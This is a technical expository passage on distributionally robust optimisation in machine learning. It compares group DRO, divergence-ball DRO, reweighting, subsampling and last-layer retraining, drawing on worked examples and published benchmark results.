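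The evidence from real networks is mostly experimental. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with 5,000 training images of each. They used 17 weightings, ranging from 256:1 in favour of one class to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, there was no clear relationship. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random starting point. (Each of the 17 models was a majority vote of nine runs, which removes some random variation, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.)

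An L2 penalty restored some of the effect, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. This fits the theory, because an L2 penalty stops the parameters from growing without limit and dropout doesn't.

The effect of batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, is harder to explain. In a residual network that used it, weighting the training examples still had an effect after 1,000 passes through the data, but the effect disappeared when Byrd and Lipton removed batch normalisation. They don't know why. ResNet-50 also uses batch normalisation, which might help explain why group DRO beat ERM by 16.9 points on Waterbirds even when both fitted the training data perfectly. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the same network showed no difference between the two methods on CelebA.

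### Why a divergence ball ranks classifiers by average error

The argument by Hu and colleagues, introduced in the second section, starts from the 0-1 loss, which only counts errors. Under this loss, divergence-ball DRO ranks classifiers in the same order as ERM, regardless of how well the model fits the data.

If a model's error rate is $e$, its CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the smaller of $e/\alpha$ and 1. Model A therefore had a lower CVaR than model B at $\alpha = 0.1$ in the first section, and B would not have had the lower CVaR at any other $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is 0.058 or less, the two models tie at 1 because each gets every example in its worst fraction $\alpha$ wrong.

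For the chi-squared ball of radius $\rho$, the worst-case error rate is

$$e + \sqrt{2\rho\, e(1-e)}$$

until it reaches 1. At $\rho = 0.5$, this is 29% for A and 32% for B. As with CVaR, the formula contains the total number of errors but nothing about where they occur. This matters for model selection too. Anyone who chooses a penalty strength by the worst-case error rate over a divergence ball will choose the setting with the best average accuracy.

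Training uses a smooth loss instead of the 0-1 loss, and the equivalence is looser for smooth losses. Hu and colleagues have two results for such losses. In the ideal case of unlimited data and a model that can represent any function, at least one solution of divergence-ball DRO predicts the more likely label for every input, as ERM does.

The other result applies to limited data and to models such as neural networks with a single output. Wherever DRO training comes to rest, ERM with a steeper loss could also come to rest. We can see the steeper loss in the dual formula for the chi-squared ball from the second section. At the best values of $\lambda$ and $\eta$, the part that depends on the model is an ordinary average of

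$$\frac{\big(\ell(\theta; z_i) - \eta\big)_+^2}{2\lambda}$$

This is ERM with a modified loss that ignores examples whose original loss is below the threshold $\eta$ and gives the others more weight the further their loss is above it. If $\eta = 0.5$, an example with a loss of 3 gets five times the weight of one with a loss of 1. The model can differ from the one that ERM produces with the original loss because examples with high losses get more weight, but those examples may just be outliers.

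The modified loss is still sensible for classification as long as an example on the decision boundary gets some weight. For the logistic loss, such an example has a loss of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, so $\eta$ has to be below that. Hu and colleagues consider this a mild condition, though whether it holds depends on the data and the size of the ball. They also stress that all this is a problem for classification. In regression, where people often train and test with the same loss, a steeper loss can make a model more robust, provided there are no outliers.

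### Why groups escape this argument

The proofs of Hu and colleagues rely on weighting each example separately, so that all the extra weight can go to errors. If all the examples in a group must share one weight, raising the weight of the group's errors also raises the weight of its correct answers, so the worst case depends on how the errors are distributed across groups.

Hu and colleagues propose DRO with a divergence ball around the group shares instead of the individual examples. For small chi-squared balls and the 0-1 loss, the worst-case error is the average error plus $\sqrt{2\rho}$ times the size-weighted standard deviation of the groups' error rates. The worst-case error is therefore $5.8 + 11.4\sqrt{2\rho}$ per cent for model A and $6.9 + 2.7\sqrt{2\rho}$ per cent for model B. B has the lower worst-case error from a radius of only 0.008. At that radius the small group's share can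 rise from 10% to about 14%, the same break-even point as in the first section.

They tested this with linear classifiers and an L2 penalty, using a Kullback-Leibler ball of radius 0.5. In one set of tests they merged the original classes into broader ones, and treated the original classes as groups whose shares might change. The table shows the worst-case error rate over such changes, in per cent, averaged over 50 random splits of the data.

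| Dataset | ERM | DRO over individual examples | DRO over groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 35.6 | 37.8 | 31.1 |
| Satimage (satellite images) | 62.1 | 66.2 | 50.5 |
| Letter (printed letters) | 52.1 | 60.1 | 43.0 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 22.6 | 23.2 | 19.9 |

DRO over individual examples was worse than ERM on all four datasets, and DRO over groups was better. But DRO over groups also lowered average accuracy, most of all on Letter, where the average error rate rose from 17.5% to 34.2%. In a second set of tests, which used the classes as groups, DRO over individual examples beat ERM on two of eight datasets, so DRO over individual examples and ERM don't always give equally robust classifiers in practice.

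Group DRO avoids the problem that Hu and colleagues describe, but it doesn't avoid interpolation. Divergence-ball DRO can run into both problems.

### Models that cannot fit their data

A model that can't fit all its training data has to get some examples wrong, and the weights influence which ones. Xu and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers by splitting the data into a part that a linear model can separate and a part that it can't. On the second part, the parameters converge to a finite solution that depends on the weights.

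This happens in large networks when researchers retrain only the last layer. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, study this case, where the number of features $d$ is often comparable to the number of examples $n$. They assume two classes with Gaussian features and the squared loss. If the rare class makes up a fraction $p$ of the data and $\kappa = d/n$, the weight that gives both classes the same error rate is

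$$\frac{1-p}{p} + \left(\frac{1-p}{p} - 1\right)\frac{\kappa}{2p - \kappa}$$

The first term is the usual weight that balances the classes, which is 4 when $p = 0.2$. But with 512 features and 2,560 examples ($\kappa = 0.2$), the formula gives 7, and at $\kappa = 0.3$ it gives 13. Once $\kappa$ reaches 0.4, no finite weight equalises the error rates. Weighting therefore becomes gradually less effective as the model gets larger relative to the data, well before the model can fit every example. Stromberg and colleagues also retrained the last layer of a ResNet-34 to recognise straight hair in CelebA, and the best weight for the rare class was again larger when they had fewer examples.

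A large network can memorise wrong labels in its training set, even though no model can predict random labels on new data, so label noise doesn't necessarily make the example weights matter. Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels in each class, and the weights still had little effect after long training. If the network is too small or too strongly regularised to memorise the wrong labels, the weights matter, but divergence-ball DRO then puts extra weight on the mislabelled examples because their losses are high.

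### Stopping early

All the interpolation theorems describe the end of training, which can take a very long time to reach. For linear classifiers, the bound that Xu and colleagues prove on the distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks only like $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so halving its value at a thousand steps takes a million steps. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases with the most extreme weights, the proportion of predicted paraphrases took over 100 passes through the data to settle. People normally fine-tune BERT for three or four passes.

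Weighting the loss can help a network learn to distinguish rare classes earlier in training. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four handwritten digits, with 100 images each of two digits and 10 each of the other two. Under ERM, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40, common from rare digits by step 150, and the two rare digits apart only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional to class size, it made all these distinctions by about step 70.

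Their mathematical model replaces the network with one that can choose the features of every training example freely, and uses the squared loss. If the common classes are $R$ times as large as the rare ones, ERM takes $\sqrt{R}$ times as long to learn the last distinction as the first, or ten times as long for $R = 100$. With weights inversely proportional to the square root of the class size, learning the last distinction never takes more than $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$ times as long as learning the first. Both methods still end at the same solution. The analysis covers rare classes and accuracy on the training data, so it doesn't directly explain worst-group accuracy under a spurious correlation.

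Group DRO can also end up close to ordinary training because its group weights start out equal and take time to change. *STaR-DRO* (2026), which proposes a variant of group DRO, includes a run with nine groups whose weights stayed between 0.093 and 0.113, where equal weights would be 0.111. The paper describes this as effectively the same as ERM, and attributes it to step sizes that are too small or reweighting that starts too late.

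Training for a single pass avoids interpolation more directly, because the model sees each example only once, before it can memorise it. The weighted gradient therefore estimates the gradient of the weighted loss on new data. Weights then matter unless the model predicts new examples almost perfectly in every group, in which case there is no worst-group problem to solve. But Hu and colleagues' result for the 0-1 loss holds for whole distributions as well as finite samples, so a single pass doesn't solve the problem for divergence-ball DRO.

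### Losses that keep the weights effective

Wang and colleagues argue that the exponential tail of the logistic loss is to blame, and not the size of the model. They replace it with a loss that falls more slowly for large margins, roughly like $1/m^a$ for some positive $a$. With $a = 1$, the weighted loss is

$$\frac{w}{m} = \frac{1}{m/w}$$

so a weight of 10 has the same effect as dividing the margin by ten, and this matters just as much at a margin of 300 as at 3. In the two-example problem, the logistic loss leads to the direction $(0.71, -0.71, 0)$ whatever the weights. With the new loss and a weight of 9 on the first example and 1 on the second, the direction is $(0.79, -0.58, 0.20)$, and the first example's margin is 2.6 times as large as the second's.

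In an analysis of data with one common and one rare class, the best weights are more extreme than people normally use. If the common class is ten times as large, the rare class should have a weight of about 1,000, the cube of the ratio, instead of 10. With these weights, the error rate goes to zero given enough data and sufficiently distinct classes, whereas the maximum-margin classifier's error rate can stay at 12.5% or more when the imbalance is severe.

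Wang and colleagues tested the loss on a cats-and-dogs dataset with ten times as many cats as dogs, and on a 2% sample of CelebA with only 33 images in the smallest group. They trained each network until it fitted every example. Weights had little effect with cross-entropy, but with the new loss they improved test accuracy on both datasets, and larger weights improved it further. On CelebA, group DRO with the new loss had 8% higher worst-group accuracy than group DRO with the vector-scaling loss, an existing alternative that adjusts the network's outputs for each group.

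Early stopping reduced the new loss's advantage over cross-entropy, which remained statistically significant for the cats and dogs but not for CelebA. The comparison with other special losses also depended heavily on tuning. The vector-scaling loss reached 58.6% on the cats and dogs with its published range of settings, but a wider search raised that by 10% and put it 2% ahead of the new loss.

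## Does it beat simply rebalancing the data?

Group DRO keeps changing the weights of the groups during training, whereas rebalancing fixes them in advance so that every group counts equally. Rebalancing can be done by reweighting (here, drawing from each group equally often) or by subsampling (discarding examples from large groups until all groups are the same size). It needs the same group labels as group DRO, but no special algorithm. In the tuned comparison of 2019, reweighting achieved most of group DRO's improvement over ERM on two datasets and none of it on MultiNLI.

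### Convex losses

Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, and its losses on two groups are $L_1 = \theta^2$ and $L_2 = 4(1-\theta)^2$. The first group makes up 90% of the data. The table shows the $\theta$ that minimises the weighted loss for three choices of weights.

| Weights | Best $\theta$ | Loss in group 1 | Loss in group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 (ERM) | 0.31 | 0.09 | 1.92 |
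| 0.5 and 0.5 (rebalancing) | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

The last row is also the group DRO solution, because any change in $\theta$ would raise one of the two losses above 0.44. So a fixed weighting can reproduce DRO here, but equal weights overcorrect and leave the large group with the higher loss.

Sagawa and colleagues prove that such weights exist whenever the loss is convex and the sets of allowed parameters and distributions are convex and bounded. For group DRO, write $L(\theta, q) = \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta)$ for the weighted loss. Under these conditions the order of minimising and maximising doesn't matter:

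$$\min_\theta \max_q L(\theta, q) \;=\; \max_q \min_\theta L(\theta, q) \;=\; V$$

Let $\theta^*$ be the DRO solution, and let $q^*$ be the weights that solve the problem in the middle. Then

$$V = \min_\theta L(\theta, q^*) \;\le\; L(\theta^*, q^*) \;\le\; \max_q L(\theta^*, q) = V$$

Both ends equal $V$, so the term between them does too. This means that no parameters have a lower weighted loss than $\theta^*$ when the weights are $q^*$. (If several models tie for the lowest weighted loss, some of them may have a higher worst-group loss than $\theta^*$.)

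However, finding $q^*$ requires maximising over all weightings, and evaluating each one means training a model. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that reweighting with the right weights is no easier than DRO. Group DRO searches for the weights and trains the model in a single run. A practitioner could instead try a few weightings and keep the one with the best worst-group validation accuracy. This becomes laborious with many groups, but it accounts for differences in their generalisation gaps.

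### Non-convex losses

For non-convex losses, there may be no suitable weights. Sagawa and colleagues give an example with two data points. One model has a loss of 0.6 on both points, so its worst-case loss is 0.6. Two others each specialise in one point and have a loss of 1.0 on the other.

Suppose each specialist has a loss of 0 on its own point. The compromise model has a weighted loss of 0.6 whatever the weights, while the specialist in the more heavily weighted point has a weighted loss of at most 0.5. Minimising the weighted loss therefore always selects a specialist, so every fixed weighting leads to a worst-case loss of 1.0, compared with 0.6 for DRO.

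*On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing* (Słowik and Bottou, 2022) shows that the equivalence partly holds. At any local minimum of group DRO, some mixture of the groups has an average loss with zero gradient. If none did, a small step in some direction would reduce every group's loss, and therefore the worst-case loss. The paper proves a similar result for infinite sets of distributions, under an extra condition that stops the probability from drifting off to infinity.

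A zero gradient doesn't guarantee a minimum, though. In their example, the two losses are $\tanh(1+w)$ and $\tanh(1-w)$, plus a tiny quadratic term. The DRO solution is $w = 0$, where both losses are 0.76. With equal weights, the gradient there is zero, but the average loss is at a local maximum. At $w = 1$ the losses are 0.96 and 0, which average 0.48. Gradient descent on the average would move away from the DRO solution.

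Słowik and Bottou believe that very large networks mostly avoid this problem, because training tends to follow paths where the loss curves upwards in a few directions and is nearly flat in the rest. They acknowledge that this needs more evidence. If they are right, group DRO is in practice a way of finding good weights for the groups, and should be compared with other ways of choosing them.

They also prove a converse for a calibrated version of DRO, which subtracts a constant $r_g$ from each group's loss before taking the maximum. Any local minimum of a weighted loss is a local minimum of calibrated DRO if each $r_g$ equals the group's loss at that point. This result has limited practical use, since we only know the constants after training the weighted model.

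The constants matter because some groups are harder than others. If poor photographs added 1 to the second group's loss in the first example, ordinary group DRO would choose $\theta = 1$, where both losses are 1. Compared with $\theta = 0.67$, this lowers the second group's loss from 1.44 to 1 but raises the first group's from 0.44 to 1. Słowik and Bottou suggest setting $r_g$ to the lowest loss that a model can achieve when trained for group $g$ alone. In the example, this gives constants of 0 and 1 and returns $\theta$ to 0.67.

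They advise against using DRO if those separate models aren't good enough. A shorter version of the work, *On the Relation between Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Curation* (Słowik, Bottou and colleagues, 2022), explains that this is because no DRO solution can do better on a group than the best model for that group alone. This holds for the expected loss, but it's harder to apply to small samples. For example, a network trained only on the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set could answer "waterbird" every time.

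### Fifty settings for every method

The theory doesn't establish how well equal weights work in practice. Idrissi and colleagues tested this on all four standard benchmarks, using ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of learning rate, L2 penalty and batch size, and trained each combination five times. They chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group validation accuracy. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

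| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Group reweighting | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Group subsampling | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO has the highest average, almost entirely because it leads by 8.4 points on MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, group DRO and group reweighting both average 81.3%, while subsampling averages 82.2%. The three methods that use group labels in training differed significantly at the 5% level only on MultiNLI.

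Subsampling did this with very little data. On Waterbirds it kept 56 images from each group, or 224 of the 4,795, and on CelebA it kept 3.4% of the photographs. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either the tasks are too easy or the reweighting methods make poor use of the rest of the data. The median time for a pass through the data was 5 minutes with subsampling and 39 minutes with group DRO.

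Balancing only the classes, which needs no group labels in training, gave mixed results. Reweighting the classes averaged 76.2%, better than ERM and slightly better than Just Train Twice, a more complicated method that also trains without group labels. Subsampling the classes averaged 69.6%, worse than ERM. Idrissi and colleagues suggest subsampling can throw away most of an already tiny group.

### How large is the benefit over ordinary training?

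The ERM results differ greatly from those of Sagawa and colleagues, although both teams used the same kinds of network and chose models by worst-group validation accuracy. The table compares the two studies' worst-group accuracies.

| Dataset | ERM, Sagawa | ERM, Idrissi | Group DRO, Sagawa | Group DRO, Idrissi | DRO's lead, Sagawa | DRO's lead, Idrissi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 85.5 | 91.4 | 87.1 | 27.7 | 1.6 |
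| CelebA | 47.8 | 79.7 | 88.9 | 86.9 | 41.1 | 7.2 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 67.6 | 77.7 | 78.0 | 11.3 | 10.4 |

The lead shrank on the two image datasets mainly because ERM improved. On each dataset, Sagawa and colleagues tried three strengths of L2 penalty for ERM, with the batch size fixed at 128 and a learning rate chosen to keep training stable at each strength. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings, with batch sizes from 2 to 128 and learning rates that varied independently of the penalty. On Waterbirds, the best ERM setting used batches of four, so the earlier search couldn't have found it. But on CelebA, the best setting had a batch size of 128 and a penalty of 0.1, and the earlier search included both. The learning rate or the length of training may explain the improvement there, but neither study isolates the cause.

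A gain of 41 points over ERM therefore says as much about the tuning of ERM as about group DRO. But the smaller gain isn't simply the correct one either, because ERM in both studies had help from a validation set with group labels, which people who train a model in the ordinary way rarely have. Idrissi and colleagues measured what happens without that help. They also measured the effect of removing early stopping and using only the weakest L2 penalty. These are the average worst-group accuracies over the four datasets:

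| Method | Best result | Models chosen by average accuracy | Weak regularisation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.5 | 57.9 | 64.1 |
| Group reweighting | 78.4 | 61.2 | 66.4 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8 | 68.4 | 77.3 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 65.6 | 70.2 |

ERM scores 15.6 points lower when models are chosen by average accuracy, more than twice the 7 points that group DRO gains over ERM when both have group labels. When only the validation set has group labels, using them to choose the model provides much of the available benefit. Subsampling did best in both of the harder conditions, and group DRO came second.

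### Why MultiNLI is different

Idrissi and colleagues offer a conjecture to explain why group DRO leads on MultiNLI. Few of the sentence pairs contain a negation word, so a classifier has to learn other features to do well. Completely removing the correlation between negation words and the label therefore gains little, and rebalancing sacrifices much of the training data to do it. Subsampling keeps 1,521 pairs from each of the six groups, or 4.4% of the data. They argue that reweighting has a similar effect when training stops early, because the network then sees many of the rare examples repeatedly but only some of the common ones. Group DRO can penalise the correlation more flexibly because its weights change during training.

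The argument is more convincing for subsampling than for reweighting. The best reweighted model on MultiNLI trained for two passes, and with equal sampling it would see about two thirds of the pairs that lack a negation word in that time. Idrissi and colleagues use CelebA as their example. By their formula, the reweighted model sees 44% of the examples in the large groups after one pass and about 83% after three, though they give 44% as the figure for three passes. Yet reweighting and subsampling did about equally well on MultiNLI, so losing data can't be the whole explanation.

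Equal weights may be the wrong weights, as in the first example of this section. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found that worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size. It cites other work from 2025 that found that the best mixture for this dataset contains more of the large groups. Group DRO may have won because it could find such a mixture. Neither Sagawa and colleagues nor Idrissi and colleagues included fixed but unequal group weights in their comparisons, so their results don't show whether the weights have to change during training.

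### Why discarding data can help

Throwing away more than 95% of the training data can, surprisingly, improve a model's worst-group performance. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, using the maximum-margin classifier from the previous section. That classifier depends only on the most extreme points of each class, and these points are more extreme in a larger sample.

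Suppose two classes of points on a line are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, centred at −4 and 4. The first has 10,000 training examples and the second has 100. The maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between the rightmost point of the first class and the leftmost point of the second. On average, these points lie 3.85 and 2.51 from their respective centres, so the boundary is typically at about 0.67, closer to the small class. The small class's error rate there is 0.044%. If we keep only 100 examples of each class, the boundary is zero on average. At zero, both classes have an error rate of about 0.003%, roughly a fourteenth of the small class's earlier rate.

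Whether discarding data helps depends on the tails of the distribution. If each class is spread evenly over an interval of length 1, the most extreme point is typically within 0.01 of the end with 100 examples and within 0.0001 with 10,000. The boundary then moves by only 0.005, so discarding data doesn't help.

Imbalance between groups changes the boundary's direction rather than its position. Chaudhuri and colleagues assume two features, one that predicts the label in every group and one that is spurious. If the large groups reach far enough beyond the small ones, the small groups no longer affect the boundary, and the classifier relies on the spurious feature. Making the groups equal in size removes this bias.

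Reweighting can't do the same, because it leaves the maximum-margin classifier unchanged. This agrees with Idrissi and colleagues' results under weak regularisation, where subsampling lost 1.5 points and reweighting lost 12. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), which presents a software library for robustness testing, describes a similar result from a separate 2020 paper by Sagawa and others. In models large enough to fit all their training data, subsampling the majority group lowered the minority group's error, but upweighting the minority group did not.

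Real classifiers may not get close enough to the maximum-margin solution for this explanation to apply directly. Hill and colleagues trained the last layer of a network for ten times the usual number of steps, and it still had not converged to that solution. A group's smallest margin was also a poor predictor of its test accuracy. Still, when Chaudhuri and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on the features of a fine-tuned ResNet-50, balancing the data raised worst-group accuracy from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The gains were about as large when they reduced the 2,048 features to four.

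### Retraining only the last layer

That experiment follows a method called deep feature reweighting, from Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. It has three steps:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on all the training data, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer, which turns the network's features into a prediction, and freeze the rest.
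3. Fit a new last layer by logistic regression on a small set of data with equally many examples from each group.

In their main experiments, they took the balanced data from the validation set and averaged the last layers from ten random balanced subsets. The table compares worst-group accuracies in per cent. The results for group DRO and subsampling come from earlier work.

| Dataset | ERM | Group subsampling | Last-layer retraining | Group DRO |
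|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 89.1 | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 85.6 | 88.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 68.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | not given | 70.1 | 69.9 |

Last-layer retraining is close to group DRO on every dataset except MultiNLI, where it is 3 points behind. It needs group labels only for the validation set and takes very little computation once the network is trained. However, it trains on data that group DRO uses only to choose a model. This gives it an advantage on Waterbirds, because the validation set has more waterbirds on land than the training set.

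The MultiNLI result also supports the conjecture of Idrissi and colleagues that subsampling does badly on this dataset because it leaves too little data for learning the features. Balancing the data for the last layer alone gave 74.7%, compared with 68.9% when they balanced the data for the whole network. The new last layer did better with fewer balanced examples, about 600 per group judging by how Sagawa and colleagues split the data, compared with 1,521 for subsampling.

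### What ordinary training has already learned

Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether ERM learns to recognise the birds or only the backgrounds. They trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds and tested them on the usual images and on birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, usual images | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| Backgrounds unrelated to the bird | 91.9 | 94.7 |
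| 95% of birds on their usual background | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% of birds on their usual background | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The training data for the network in the third row included no waterbirds on land, and the network did badly when bird and background conflicted. But on images without the background, it recognised the birds almost as well as a network trained on grey backgrounds. It had learned features for both the bird and the background, and gave too much weight to the background.

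All these networks had already been trained on ImageNet, which might explain why they had good features for birds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore trained networks from scratch on images with two halves. The top half showed a handwritten 0 or 1, which is easy to learn, and the bottom half showed something harder that determined the label. When the two halves always agreed in training, the networks relied on the digit and got every conflicting image wrong. A new last layer could still give the correct answer when the bottom half showed other digits or clothing, but not reliably when it showed cars and trucks. When the halves agreed in 99% of the training images, a new last layer worked for all three.

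So group DRO may not need to improve the features much. Kirichenko and colleagues summarise follow-up work by Izmailov and others, which found that ERM's features were highly competitive with those of group DRO on several datasets. If so, the remaining problem is to find a good linear classifier on fixed features. Logistic regression is convex, so by the argument at the start of this section, some fixed weighting of the groups gives the same last layer as group DRO would, provided the parameters are bounded.

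### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

In 2025, *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* described last-layer retraining as the state of the art for group robustness. Hill and colleagues then asked why it sometimes helps even when the data for the last layer are unbalanced. They varied the small groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the large ones, separately for each of the two training stages, while keeping the amount of data in each stage constant.

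Retraining the last layer clearly improved on ERM only when the retraining data were better balanced than the original training data. When they were less balanced, retraining lowered worst-group accuracy. It gave about the same worst-group accuracy as training the whole network on equally balanced data, with the closest match on CivilComments. So the benefit came from the balance of the data, not from training in two stages. Some methods that seem to work without balanced groups balance them indirectly, for example by giving more weight to held-out examples that the first model gets wrong.

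Good features are still necessary, and not every dataset provides them. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) had already found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that, on medical data, retraining the last layer can raise worst-group accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

Delzer and Bender (2026) compared group DRO with last-layer retraining on small datasets, mostly using networks trained from scratch. Group DRO generally corrected the models more strongly but took longer to converge. Both methods had the same few rare examples, but group DRO could also use the rest of the training data and change the features. With eight examples in each rare group, a balanced set of four groups contains only 32 images, which is very few for fitting even a last layer. But on the artificial squares with rare groups in both classes,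 group DRO's gain came with lower accuracy in the large groups.

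## Can it help when the groups are not labelled?

Group DRO and rebalancing need a group label for every training example, and these labels are often unavailable. A company that runs a speech recogniser may not ask users about their background, and may not know in advance which accents will cause trouble. Divergence-ball DRO needs no labels of this kind, and in theory it protects every group above a chosen size. In experiments it has been less reliable, because many of the examples with the highest losses don't belong to a neglected group.

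### A bound for every group above a certain size

As the first section explained, CVaR at level $\alpha$ bounds the training loss of any group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, because its cap allows all the weight to be spread evenly over that group. For a group $G$ with $n_G \ge \alpha N$ of the $N$ training examples, this means

$$L_G(\theta) \;=\; \sum_{i \in G} \frac{1}{n_G}\,\ell(\theta; z_i) \;\le\; \max_{q:\; q_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha N}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\,\ell(\theta; z_i) \;=\; \text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta)$$

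A chi-squared ball gives the same protection if it is wide enough. The weighting above has a divergence of $\frac{1}{2}(N/n_G - 1)$, so a radius of $\frac{1}{2}(1/\alpha - 1)$ is sufficient. For groups that make up a tenth of the data, that radius is 4.5. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, prove the bound for a radius of $\frac{1}{2}(1/\alpha - 1)^2$ on the same scale, which is 40.5 for the same groups. The larger ball also works but gives a looser bound.

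The bound can be loose, which is why model B in the first section had the higher CVaR but the lower worst-group error. The bound is tightest when losses vary much more between groups than within them. For example, if 90 examples from one group each have a loss of 0.2 and 10 from another each have a loss of 1.2, the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 1.2, which is the small group's loss. But if 10 of the examples in the large group have a loss of 3 instead, the CVaR is 3, and a training step gives the small group no weight.

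### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto and colleagues wanted to protect unknown groups because of a feedback loop. People who get poor results from a service tend to stop using it, so their group supplies less data, and the next model performs worse for that group. In their mathematical model, the size of each group in the next round is the number of users who stay plus a fixed number of new ones. The higher a group's loss, the fewer of its users stay.

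ERM can be unstable here even if it starts out fair. In one of their examples, the model outputs a single number, which one group wants to be −1 and the other wants to be 1. The loss is the squared distance, and a fraction $e^{-\text{loss}}$ of each group stays. When the groups are the same size, ERM chooses 0 and both have a loss of 1. If one group is slightly larger, the output moves towards the number it wants, and more of its members stay. Near the balanced state, the difference in size grows by about 10% per round.

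Hashimoto and colleagues then simulated two groups of users and a linear classifier. One decision boundary worked well for both groups, but the best boundary for either group alone did no better than guessing on the other. With ERM, accuracy on the group that became the minority collapsed after about 300 rounds in most runs. With DRO over a chi-squared ball, it stayed at about 80%.

They also studied text autocompletion. They trained simple language models on 366,361 tweets, varying the proportions of African-American English and Standard-American English. Crowdworkers then copied tweets from one of the two dialects using one of these models, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used the 1,000 responses to simulate how the user base would develop. DRO raised the African-American English group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0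 and the share of its users who stayed from 0.70 to 0.85, with only slight losses for the other group.

The crowdworkers were assigned without regard to their own dialect, and the changes over time are simulated, so this is indirect evidence about real users. The African-American English group also ended up more satisfied than the majority under DRO. The workers' comments suggest that they particularly liked having slang completed, which the training loss doesn't measure. Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the high-loss examples that DRO protects may not match the demographic groups that have suffered discrimination.

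### New data and measured gains

The CVaR bound applies to training losses. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study how well a robust model trained on a finite sample performs on the whole distribution. They prove upper and lower bounds on the achievable accuracy, and find that robustness sometimes slows learning from additional data. This is plausible because fewer examples determine the result. With 10,000 examples, CVaR at $\alpha = 0.01$ averages only the 100 highest losses.

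Levy and colleagues summarise one of these results for the chi-squared ball. A sample of order $\rho^2 d/\epsilon^2$ is enough for the robust loss on the sample to be within $\epsilon$ of its true value for all parameter values at once, where $\rho$ is the radius of the ball and $d$ is the number of parameters. Tripling the radius multiplies this sample size by nine.

Duchi and Namkoong report that DRO often performed better on real tasks, including on unknown subpopulations. Levy and colleagues repeated one of these experiments, which involved recognising handwritten and typed digits. DRO lowered the worst subgroup's loss by 17.5% to 27% compared with ERM with a tuned L2 penalty, while average loss and accuracy hardly changed. But the worst subgroup's accuracy improved only slightly, which is possible because loss can fall without any answers changing.

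On ImageNet, DRO lowered the loss in the ten worst classes by 5% to 10% and raised their accuracy by about 4 points. Average accuracy fell by about 1 point and the average loss rose by up to 10%. In both experiments, Levy and colleagues tuned the DRO settings for the hardest part of the data, so the gains depended on knowing which part was hardest.

They conclude that DRO is more likely to help when the data contain distinct subgroups and when good calibration matters as well as accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct. The small effect on accuracy fits Hu and colleagues' theorem that divergence-ball DRO ranks classifiers by average error when the loss only counts errors.

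### Wrong labels and other outliers

A high loss can mean that the model fits a group poorly or that the label is wrong. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 training examples belong to a poorly fitted group and 200 of the others have wrong labels. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.3 in the poorly fitted group, each of those examples has a loss of 1.2. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 everywhere else, each mislabelled example has a loss of 3.0. CVaR at $\alpha = 0.01$ then gives all its weight to mislabelled examples, and at $\alpha = 0.03$ it still gives them two thirds. The problem gets worse as the model improves, because at a probability of 0.99 a mislabelled example has a loss of 4.6.

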